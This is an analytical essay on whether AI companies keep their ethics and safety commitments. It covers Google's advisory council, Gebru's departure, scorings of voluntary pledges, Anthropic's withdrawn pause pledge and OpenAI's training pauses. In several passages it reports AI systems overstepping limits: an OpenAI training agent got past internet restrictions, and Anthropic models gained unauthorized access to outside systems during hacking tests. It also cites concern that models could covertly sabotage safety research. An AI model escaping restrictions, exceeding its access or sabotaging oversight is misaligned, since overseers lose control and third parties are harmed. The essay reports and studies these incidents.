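Walker (2019) announced Google's council on March 26 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members were to meet four times that year, discuss subjects such as face recognition, and publish a report. On April 4 Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

Most of the anger concerned Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed LGBT rights. Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition for her removal. MIT Technology Review noted that another member, Dyan Gibbens, was controversial because she ran a company developing autonomous systems for the defense industry.

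In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) replied that she had expected to test her views against those of people who disagreed. She wrote that employees had called her a bigot, although she was a 69-year-old Black woman who had helped integrate a white school at 12. The petitioners thought that people AI might harm should not have to accept an adviser who opposed their rights.

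Other critics were more concerned with the council's powers than with its members. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness argued that such a group needs the authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change a fast-moving product, and criticized Google for announcing the members without explaining how it had chosen them. By Wagner's conditions, the council offered outside participation but weak oversight.

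Joanna Bryson, a council member, believed Google wanted real criticism. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she wrote that the members were going to spend a whole day testing a face recognition policy Google had drafted internally, and that the staff she met seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do.

Because the council never met, nobody can know whether Google would have followed its advice. Its short life shows how easily a company can dissolve a board whose existence depends solely on that company. The employees influenced Google's ethics policy more than the council did, although they had no formal role in it.

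### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google was already using these models in its search engine. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that in late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru's manager was allowed to read her a document listing the paper's faults but not to send it to her.

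Gebru offered to remove her name if Google made future reviews more transparent and told her who had reviewed the paper. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was ready. She also sent colleagues an angry email about how Google treated women and minorities. The next day, Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

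Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces that email and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division.

| | Gebru | Dean |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She told the public relations and policy staff before writing the paper, and heard nothing of substance for two months | Reviewers got the paper one day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks |
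| Quality | More than 30 researchers had received it for comment | It ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias |
| Process | Managers ordered a retraction and would not discuss it | A team reviewed it in the normal way and gave the authors reasons |

Dean complained about missing research, which journals usually deal with by asking for revisions. His complaint doesn't explain why Gebru could not see the criticism in writing. Dean also acknowledged that someone at Google had approved the paper for submission, and pointed out that the company had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her colleagues. So Google let the team publish, but managers could withdraw that permission when a paper concerned one of the company's own products.

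Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had copied confidential documents out of the company. Sources told Simonite that she had been collecting her notes on incidents of alleged discrimination. The disputed paper still came out at an academic conference the next month, after Google had lost both leaders of the team.

### What codes and ethics staff change

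In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories, each with an ethical choice. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The code had no observed effect on participants' decisions.

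The experiment could have missed a small effect, and some participants may already have agreed with the code. It also tested only the effect of reading the code, without any enforcement. A code might still help an engineer who wants something to cite when refusing an order. But a company can't assume that publishing principles will change what its programmers do.

Hiring people to apply the principles works somewhat better. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly, but the ethics workers rarely had the authority to require changes. They described three obstacles.

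Teams put launch dates first and often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model, when any serious objection would delay the product. Companies also rewarded staff for results such as revenue and user numbers, which were easier to measure than fairness. One intern was assigned to find evidence that slowing a platform down would save money in the long run, but never saw any that was strong enough. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

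Some ethics workers still succeeded, and had good experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage. One very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. Ali and colleagues conclude that companies do carry out ethics recommendations, but inconsistently, and they reject a simple charge of ethics-washing. One of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or other worries, so the sample may miss the worst cases.

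Two cases support the view that ethics teams can matter. After users complained in 2020 that Twitter's photo-cropping software favored white faces, the company's researchers tested it and found a modest bias toward white people and toward women. They concluded that people should choose their own crops, and in 2021 Twitter stopped cropping most single photos in its mobile apps. Most of Twitter's ethics team lost their jobs after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Earlier that year, Microsoft began withdrawing tools that claimed to read emotions from faces, under a new internal standard for responsible AI. Both companies gave up little by making these changes, so the cases don't show what happens when ethical concerns threaten a major product.

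Bietti warns against "ethics bashing", in which critics equate ethics with boards and voluntary schemes, and so dismiss moral reasoning along with them. She sees ethics as a way to work out which policies are better, including whether a law would be better than a board. Critics who call a board a sham are relying on a moral judgment about what the company owes the public. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022) places some of the blame on ethicists' focus on principles, dilemmas and theory.

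Bietti's point is more a defense of ethics as a subject than of any particular ethics team. For a team, it matters whether product managers have to listen to it, and in Ali's interviews they usually didn't have to.

### Who pays the academics

Outside academics could provide the independence that employees lack, unless they depend on the same companies. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They checked résumés and websites for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, then widened the search to include student funding and past jobs. The percentages they report cover only professors whose history they could establish.

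| Professors | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure counts even a student internship years ago as a tie. It is probably also too high, because one internship is enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out requires a fairly complete résumé. Another 16 professors with ethics papers had unknown histories, and if none of them had a tie, the share would be 65%. Professors who wrote about ethics did not differ from other AI researchers in direct funding, so the figures provide no evidence that companies singled them out.

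Companies also had links to academic workshops on AI ethics. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference, had an organizer with current or recent ties to these companies. The exception featured heads of AI from four big banks.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's, and acknowledge several objections to the comparison. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarette makers. The harm an algorithm does is harder to trace than a death from smoking. Critics of AI may need a company's cooperation to study its systems. Documents released in lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but no such documents show that technology companies meant to influence academics. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore don't allege intent,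 and argue that funding can shape research without it.

They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues had been defensive about their funding. That reaction may get readers' attention, but it isn't evidence. A larger weakness is that they measured who received money and not what the recipients concluded. Barnes and Bero could compare reviews by industry-affiliated authors, who nearly always found passive smoking harmless, with 75 reviews by unaffiliated authors, but among the professors with ethics papers, only one is known to have had no tie.

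### From "ethics" to "safety" at OpenAI

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied how OpenAI's public language changed between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications that mentioned ethics. They counted groups of related words by year, used software to find clusters of topics, and read the passages about ethics. The table gives some of their yearly counts for the website.

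| Word group | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe, safety | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. The word appeared in a larger share of its research publications (31 of 180).

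Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, favoring technical experts over social scientists and the communities that AI affects. They also find "significant ethics washing". The word counts from OpenAI's website only partly support the first conclusion. Safety and risk language did come to dominate, but the site never used much ethics vocabulary, and the word "ethics" was most frequent in 2024. The yearly totals also depend on how much the company published.

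Word counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as the term for the rule by which a program chooses its next action. The researchers caught this by reading the passages closely, but they did not compare OpenAI's language with its conduct, and they recommend that others do so.

The charge of ethics-washing fits the evidence poorly, because OpenAI's website almost never uses the word "ethics". If the website gave readers a false impression, it more likely did so with "safety", which it used about a hundred times as often in 2024.

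## Whether frontier AI companies have kept their safety promises

Outsiders can check whether an AI company has kept a promise only if the promise is specific enough. In 2023 the White House secured such promises from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Apple joined in 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and the government set up no way to monitor compliance.

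### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, limits access to staff who need it, and has a program to detect insiders who might steal them.

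A company scored 1 on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. The scoring excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 363 (about 76%), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

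| Commitment | Average of all 16 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reporting on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing safety information | 53% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Attacking models to find their flaws | 35% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
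| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

The last row has two averages because the paper reports one that gives Palantir, a data analysis company, no marks and another that gives it full marks.

Half of the companies made no images or audio and got full marks because they had nothing to label, which raised the average in the first row to 92%. The other eight averaged about 84%.

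Only Google and the start-up Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. This fits what ethics workers told Ali and colleagues, that such staff could rarely require changes to a product.

Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on their documents, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. By contrast, researchers who judged chemical companies by their toxic releases found that members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies. Because the AI scores are based on documents, Forum members may simply be better at showing that they comply. The Forum publishes guidance meant partly to help them meet voluntary commitments.

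### What public documents cannot show

A score of 0 doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might also have a good program for catching insiders but keep it secret so that thieves learn nothing about it. Airport security officials have the same reason for secrecy. Still, at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

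A score of 1 doesn't prove much either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them.

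A high score therefore shows that a company has published a policy or described a practice. Staff may still ignore the policy, or follow it without making the models safer. Checking for either problem would require internal test results, security audits and records of who can stop a launch.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies. In the July edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control.

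These grades measure the quality of a company's practices, not whether it kept its promises, so a company could fail without having broken any. But the reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain danger levels.

Together, the index and the work of Wang and colleagues show a plainer failure, one that anyone can check without access to a company's files. In May 2024, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were among 16 companies that signed commitments in Seoul whose core component was safety frameworks. Two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai had not published a framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

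Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out weaknesses in the index. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several reviewers share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral, which did not, objected that the method penalizes companies that release their weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This may be fair for some of the grades, but a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework.

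### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. The company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. On February 24, 2026, it dropped the pledge to pause.

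One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model was dangerous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and by the time they ended more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company to build alone.

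Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead.

Williams and Freund also write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Meta faced a similar incentive when its own research could be used against it in court.

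Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it had promised. It carried out the part that came due by turning on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for the relevant models in May 2025, and its new policy keeps those safeguards. But before reaching the higher levels, where pausing would have been hardest, it withdrew its pledge to pause.

The old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The written pledge was therefore conditional, but Williams and Freund note that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Readers who relied on the company's summary had good reason to feel misled, even if no sentence in the policy was false.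 The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believed the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress on them. The reports also cover models it uses internally, if it thinks they pose significant extra risks. Outsiders can check whether the reports appear on time, but they will have more trouble checking the contents, because the policy requires outside review only under narrow conditions, which none of Anthropic's models met in February.

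Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to prefer it to a pledge the company wouldn't have kept. Even before the change, they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their argument is a reasonable defense of the new policy, but it implies that the public had been giving Anthropic too much credit for the old one. In 2025, BP also brought its promises closer to its conduct by promising less.

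Unlike BP, Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place, and its original policy had effects that outlasted the pledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such frameworks, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped shape those rules.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

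OpenAI had also weakened its pledge to pause, according to the July index, yet the company paused twice in the next three months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this training, a model tries things and gets rewarded for good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold afterward.

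One cause OpenAI gave was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

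In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

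Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for companies to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it was still working toward a full safety case of the kind used in other dangerous industries.

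These pauses are better evidence of real care than a published policy, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have found an easier way. They also show that a pledge is a poor guide to whether a company will pause. But both pauses protected OpenAI as well as the public, since a model that breaks into other people's computers could bring lawsuits. The August pause is stronger evidence of care than the other, because OpenAI was responding partly to a danger that had not yet caused harm.

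Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Outsiders could see that the new model was late, but not which training runs had stopped. OpenAI also gave no dollar figure for the cost of stopping them, whereas BP's spending on low-carbon energy was public.

The August safeguards also failed to prevent an agent's escape about a month later, in September. OpenAI had said it designed its new network controls so that a single breach would not give a model unauthorized internet access. OpenAI may not have finished installing the controls, which would be policy-practice decoupling, or they may have been in place and not worked, which would be means-ends decoupling.

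### When a safety score measures general ability

Companies also support their safety claims with benchmark scores. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and co-authors tested whether such scores measure anything separate from a model's general ability. For dozens of models, they combined results from knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score, using the combination that best captured how the models differed. They then checked whether more capable models also ranked higher on each safety benchmark.

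The usual measure for this is a rank correlation. It is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated:

*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of models. The example below uses five models and invented scores, with ranks in parentheses from lowest to highest.

| Model | Capability score | Safety test 1 | Safety test 2 |
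|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (1) | 30 (1) | 55 (3) |
| B | 35 (2) | 45 (3) | 70 (5) |
| C | 50 (3) | 41 (2) | 40 (1) |
| D | 65 (4) | 62 (4) | 62 (4) |
| E | 80 (5) | 75 (5) | 50 (2) |

On test 1, only B and C are out of order, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On test 2, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is −0.3. A better score on test 1 may therefore mean only that the model is more capable. Work on safety itself is a more likely explanation for a better score on test 2.

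Ren and co-authors found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. They measured these correlations on models that are now more than two years old, and the exact figures could change for models trained differently. Researchers can still apply the method to any new benchmark for which enough models have scores.

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities can still be useful, because users are safer if more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and co-authors proposed restricting "AI safety" research to goals that can be separated from general progress. This restriction helps show where extra effort is needed but could leave out properties that matter.

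*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper, applies the term more broadly, to current tests that systematically overestimate how safe language models are. It describes five ways this happens, argues that published results already contain evidence of each, and combines them in a Safety Washing Index, a checklist for auditors. By this definition, a model can be safety-washed even if its developer sincerely believes the scores, much as health officials once believed the tar ratings on cigarettes. The index is still a proposal, so it doesn't yet show which companies overstate their safety most.

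Newer benchmarks are designed to be harder to game. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. One part of the index tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them. But the index scores only the models' answers, so a company could do well on it and still neglect the security of its model weights.

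### The November statement, the FTC and the lawsuit

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the group accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

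Anthropic had responded on the pledge in February by arguing that a company can't manage these risks alone. That argument may justify not pausing alone, but it is a weaker defense of trying to be first. One of the signers, Max Tegmark, chairs the institute that had ranked Anthropic first in July. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the top grade was only a C+.

The FTC may be able to get evidence that these critics lack. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Internal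 documents exposed the gap between what tobacco companies and Facebook said and what they knew. But a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and internal documents could also show that an AI company did what it said.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's law on unfair business practices. They cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit therefore relies more on the companies' public statements about the danger than on broken promises. If it succeeds on that basis, executives at other companies may decide it is safer not to give such warnings publicly.

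## Where the analogies with frontier AI hold and where they fail

The record of other industries suggests an argument about frontier AI companies:

1. Outsiders can't observe how safe an AI company's models are.
2. Looking safe benefits the company.
3. A company that exaggerates its safety loses little if someone catches it.
4. Where all of this was true in other industries, companies often made a show of responsibility.
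5. We should therefore expect AI companies to do the same.

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest defends a strong version of the analogy in *We've been here before!* (2026). She argues that companies have often lied to sell products, that nothing suggests AI companies are different, and that much suggests they knowingly mislead people. Like the tobacco industry, they fund researchers whose conflicts of interest often go unmentioned. Guest adds that regulators struggle to restrain even tobacco companies, whose harm nobody disputes. Philip Morris International, for example, bought a maker of inhalers for lung disease in 2021.

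Abdalla and Abdalla's figures give some support to Guest's point about funding. Guest's claim about lying is less well supported, because Guest relies partly on a European collection of case studies about ignored warnings, which will contain few companies that behaved well.

In another version of the argument, competition for funding undermines safety commitments even if no one lies. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and investors can pay for it, and they expect a return. A developer that gave up too much profit for safety would lose its funding to a less careful rival. The companies that stay at the frontier therefore behave like ordinary profit-maximizers, whatever their founders intended, and abandon their safety frameworks when these become inconvenient.

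Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause fits this prediction, as does Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board had dismissed him as chief executive, but he was back within five days, after Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff. OpenAI's two costly training pauses fit less well.

### Whether outsiders can observe safety

Facebook is the closest precedent because it held the records of what its users saw, as AI companies hold the records of their training runs, internal tests and unreleased models. But anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, much as engineers could test Volkswagen's cars by driving them. Competitors do this too. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published simulations in which it looked for misbehavior by its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese companies.

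The company itself may also fail to see a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other people's systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation group. It then searched a broader set of 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious.

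Outsiders would probably not have learned of these incidents if Anthropic had kept quiet. The premise therefore mostly holds for what happens inside the companies, but only partly for the products they sell.

### Whether looking safe pays

Investors once rewarded companies for executive pay plans that the companies never used, and BP's advertising protected its gasoline prices after the oil spill. An AI company could gain in similar ways. Businesses want a careful supplier to handle their data, many researchers want a responsible employer, and legislators may see less need for rules if a company already seems to be managing the danger. Nobody seems to have measured this gain for AI companies as Barrage and colleagues did for BP.

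But a company that talks about safety also invites criticism. Activists once denounced BP more than Exxon, and the organizers of the November statement singled out Anthropic, although it had ranked first in the AI Safety Index. The organizers may have had other reasons, such as Anthropic's size and its plan to go public, but another company could still conclude that it would draw less criticism by promising nothing.

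Customers also want a capable model, and they may leave if safeguards make it slow or block harmless requests. This gives companies a reason to prefer cosmetic measures, which make them look safe without changing the product.

### Whether getting caught costs little

KLM and TotalEnergies lost very little money in court. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power could treat as a minor expense.

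Meta's experience is the best reason for executives to doubt that misleading safety claims will always cost their companies little. For years Meta's statements about safety cost it almost nothing, but in 2026 it faced a $25 billion penalty and a settlement of more than $16 billion. The European Union's AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on companies that make general-purpose models. However, the executives responsible for a misleading claim may have left the company by the time it has to pay.

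An accident could cost a company far more than a misleading statement, as BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico did. This gives AI companies a reason to take real care, but only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removes the risk, even though the safeguard is worth five times its price to the world as a whole.

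### How often a show of responsibility followed

The precedents suggest that companies often, but not always, fail to do what they claim. Companies never used about half of the executive pay plans that Westphal and Zajac examined, even though shareholders could check this more easily than outsiders can check most of what AI companies do. But the most damaging polluters disclosed less selectively than other companies, and INPO's inspectors took their work seriously. The record also overrepresents famous scandals.

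A single company can also keep some promises and neglect others. If the argument is right, AI companies should be most likely to neglect promises that are expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check, such as protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence agency. They should be likely to keep a promise to label AI-made images, because labeling is cheap and anyone can look for the label.

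### Nobody agrees how to measure safety

People can accept much of this and still find the comparisons misleading. An oil company knows what it emits and can choose to emit less, while an AI company faces a safety problem that nobody has solved, and often admits this in public. It also employs people who care about the problem and whose work may improve its products. On this view, calling its failures "safety-washing" mistakes the difficulty of the problem for dishonesty.

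People who disagree about AI safety also disagree about what the term covers. Suppose a researcher thinks human extinction from AI is a remote possibility and spends her time removing racial bias from medical software. Her employer can truthfully call this AI safety work. A critic who worries mainly about extinction may call it safety-washing, but the critic is then faulting the company for an opinion. The company can prevent the confusion by naming the danger it is working on. It would mislead people if it warned of extinction and then presented its work on making chatbots polite as the response.

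Even people who worry about the same danger disagree about how to test for it. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported finding no sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models. But the institute cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might miss such a model.

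AI safety has no agreed measure, but this difference from greenwashing is smaller than it first appears. Some environmental claims are also hard to measure, as the dispute over Verra's forest credits shows. An auditor with access can also check much of what an AI company promises, including whether it ran the tests it described, when it ran them and who approved the release. The lack of an agreed measure makes means-ends decoupling hard to detect, but it does not excuse policy-practice decoupling. It should also make readers wary of any company that calls its model safe without saying what it tested.

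### Companies that announce the danger

Tobacco companies denied for decades that cigarettes were dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 in which the risk of extinction from AI was listed alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

AI company leaders who warn that their products are dangerous may simply believe it. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI was founded, when he had no such product to advertise. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have since each published a plan for regulation that includes independent testing, though the plans differ on the US government's role.

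But support for regulation is weaker evidence of candor than it seems. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco, and its rivals complained that the law's advertising limits would protect the lead of its Marlboro brand.

The warnings may also work as advertisements. A model that could help criminals break into a power company could help the power company's engineers find the same weaknesses first, so customers can infer from a warning that the model is powerful. Cigarette makers gained nothing comparable from admitting that smoke causes cancer. Guest quotes a 1987 essay by Brian Bloomfield on the public myth of the computer as a "mechanical brain", and talk of superintelligence could feed a similar myth.

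The campaign group Public Citizen has accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning of AI cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). If the companies did lobby against regulation, that would be much stronger evidence against their candor than the publicity value of their warnings, because a true and sincere warning can still be good publicity.

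Actions that cost a company money are better evidence, and the expense of OpenAI's August training pause makes it less likely that the pause was advertising. Private documents would be better still, as they were in the tobacco case. If AI executives describe the danger to each other as they do to the public, that would suggest they mean what they say. The documents the FTC has reportedly demanded may help settle this.

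A company can sincerely warn that AI is dangerous and still engage in safety-washing by exaggerating its own precautions, and its honesty about the danger may make the exaggeration more believable. Warnings could also help the company in court, although a New Mexico jury rejected Meta's defense that it had disclosed the risks.

### Harm that could come before exposure

Researchers established the danger of smoking by showing that smokers died of lung cancer at much higher rates than nonsmokers, and after enough years the tobacco companies' denials no longer persuaded scientists. AI already causes smaller harms that people can count, but the catastrophes that AI companies warn about might happen without many earlier cases to learn from.

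Suppose, for illustration, that a company's neglect creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. If outsiders expose the neglect after seven years, about as long as it took with Volkswagen's diesels, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is almost 7%. If exposure takes 50 years, roughly as long as the tobacco companies' deception lasted, the chance is about 39%. The delay in exposing the tobacco companies also did great harm, but there was still time to save later smokers.

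Nuclear power is a closer precedent than tobacco. The accident at Three Mile Island frightened the industry into founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before any American reactor had caused mass deaths. AI companies and testers have also had near misses, including the hacking incidents of 2026. Other developers can learn from these incidents if the company or tester involved reports what happened.

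The possibility of sudden catastrophe also makes the charge of safety-washing harder to test. As with airport checkpoints, the absence of a disaster doesn't prove that the precautions work or that they are empty.

### Useful safety work and sincere staff

Safety research on AI often improves the product, whereas a scrubber on a factory chimney cleans the smoke without improving what the factory makes. For example, training a model on people's judgments of its answers makes it less likely to help with a crime and better at following instructions. A company therefore has a commercial reason to pay for this work, so real care is cheaper here than in several of the older cases.

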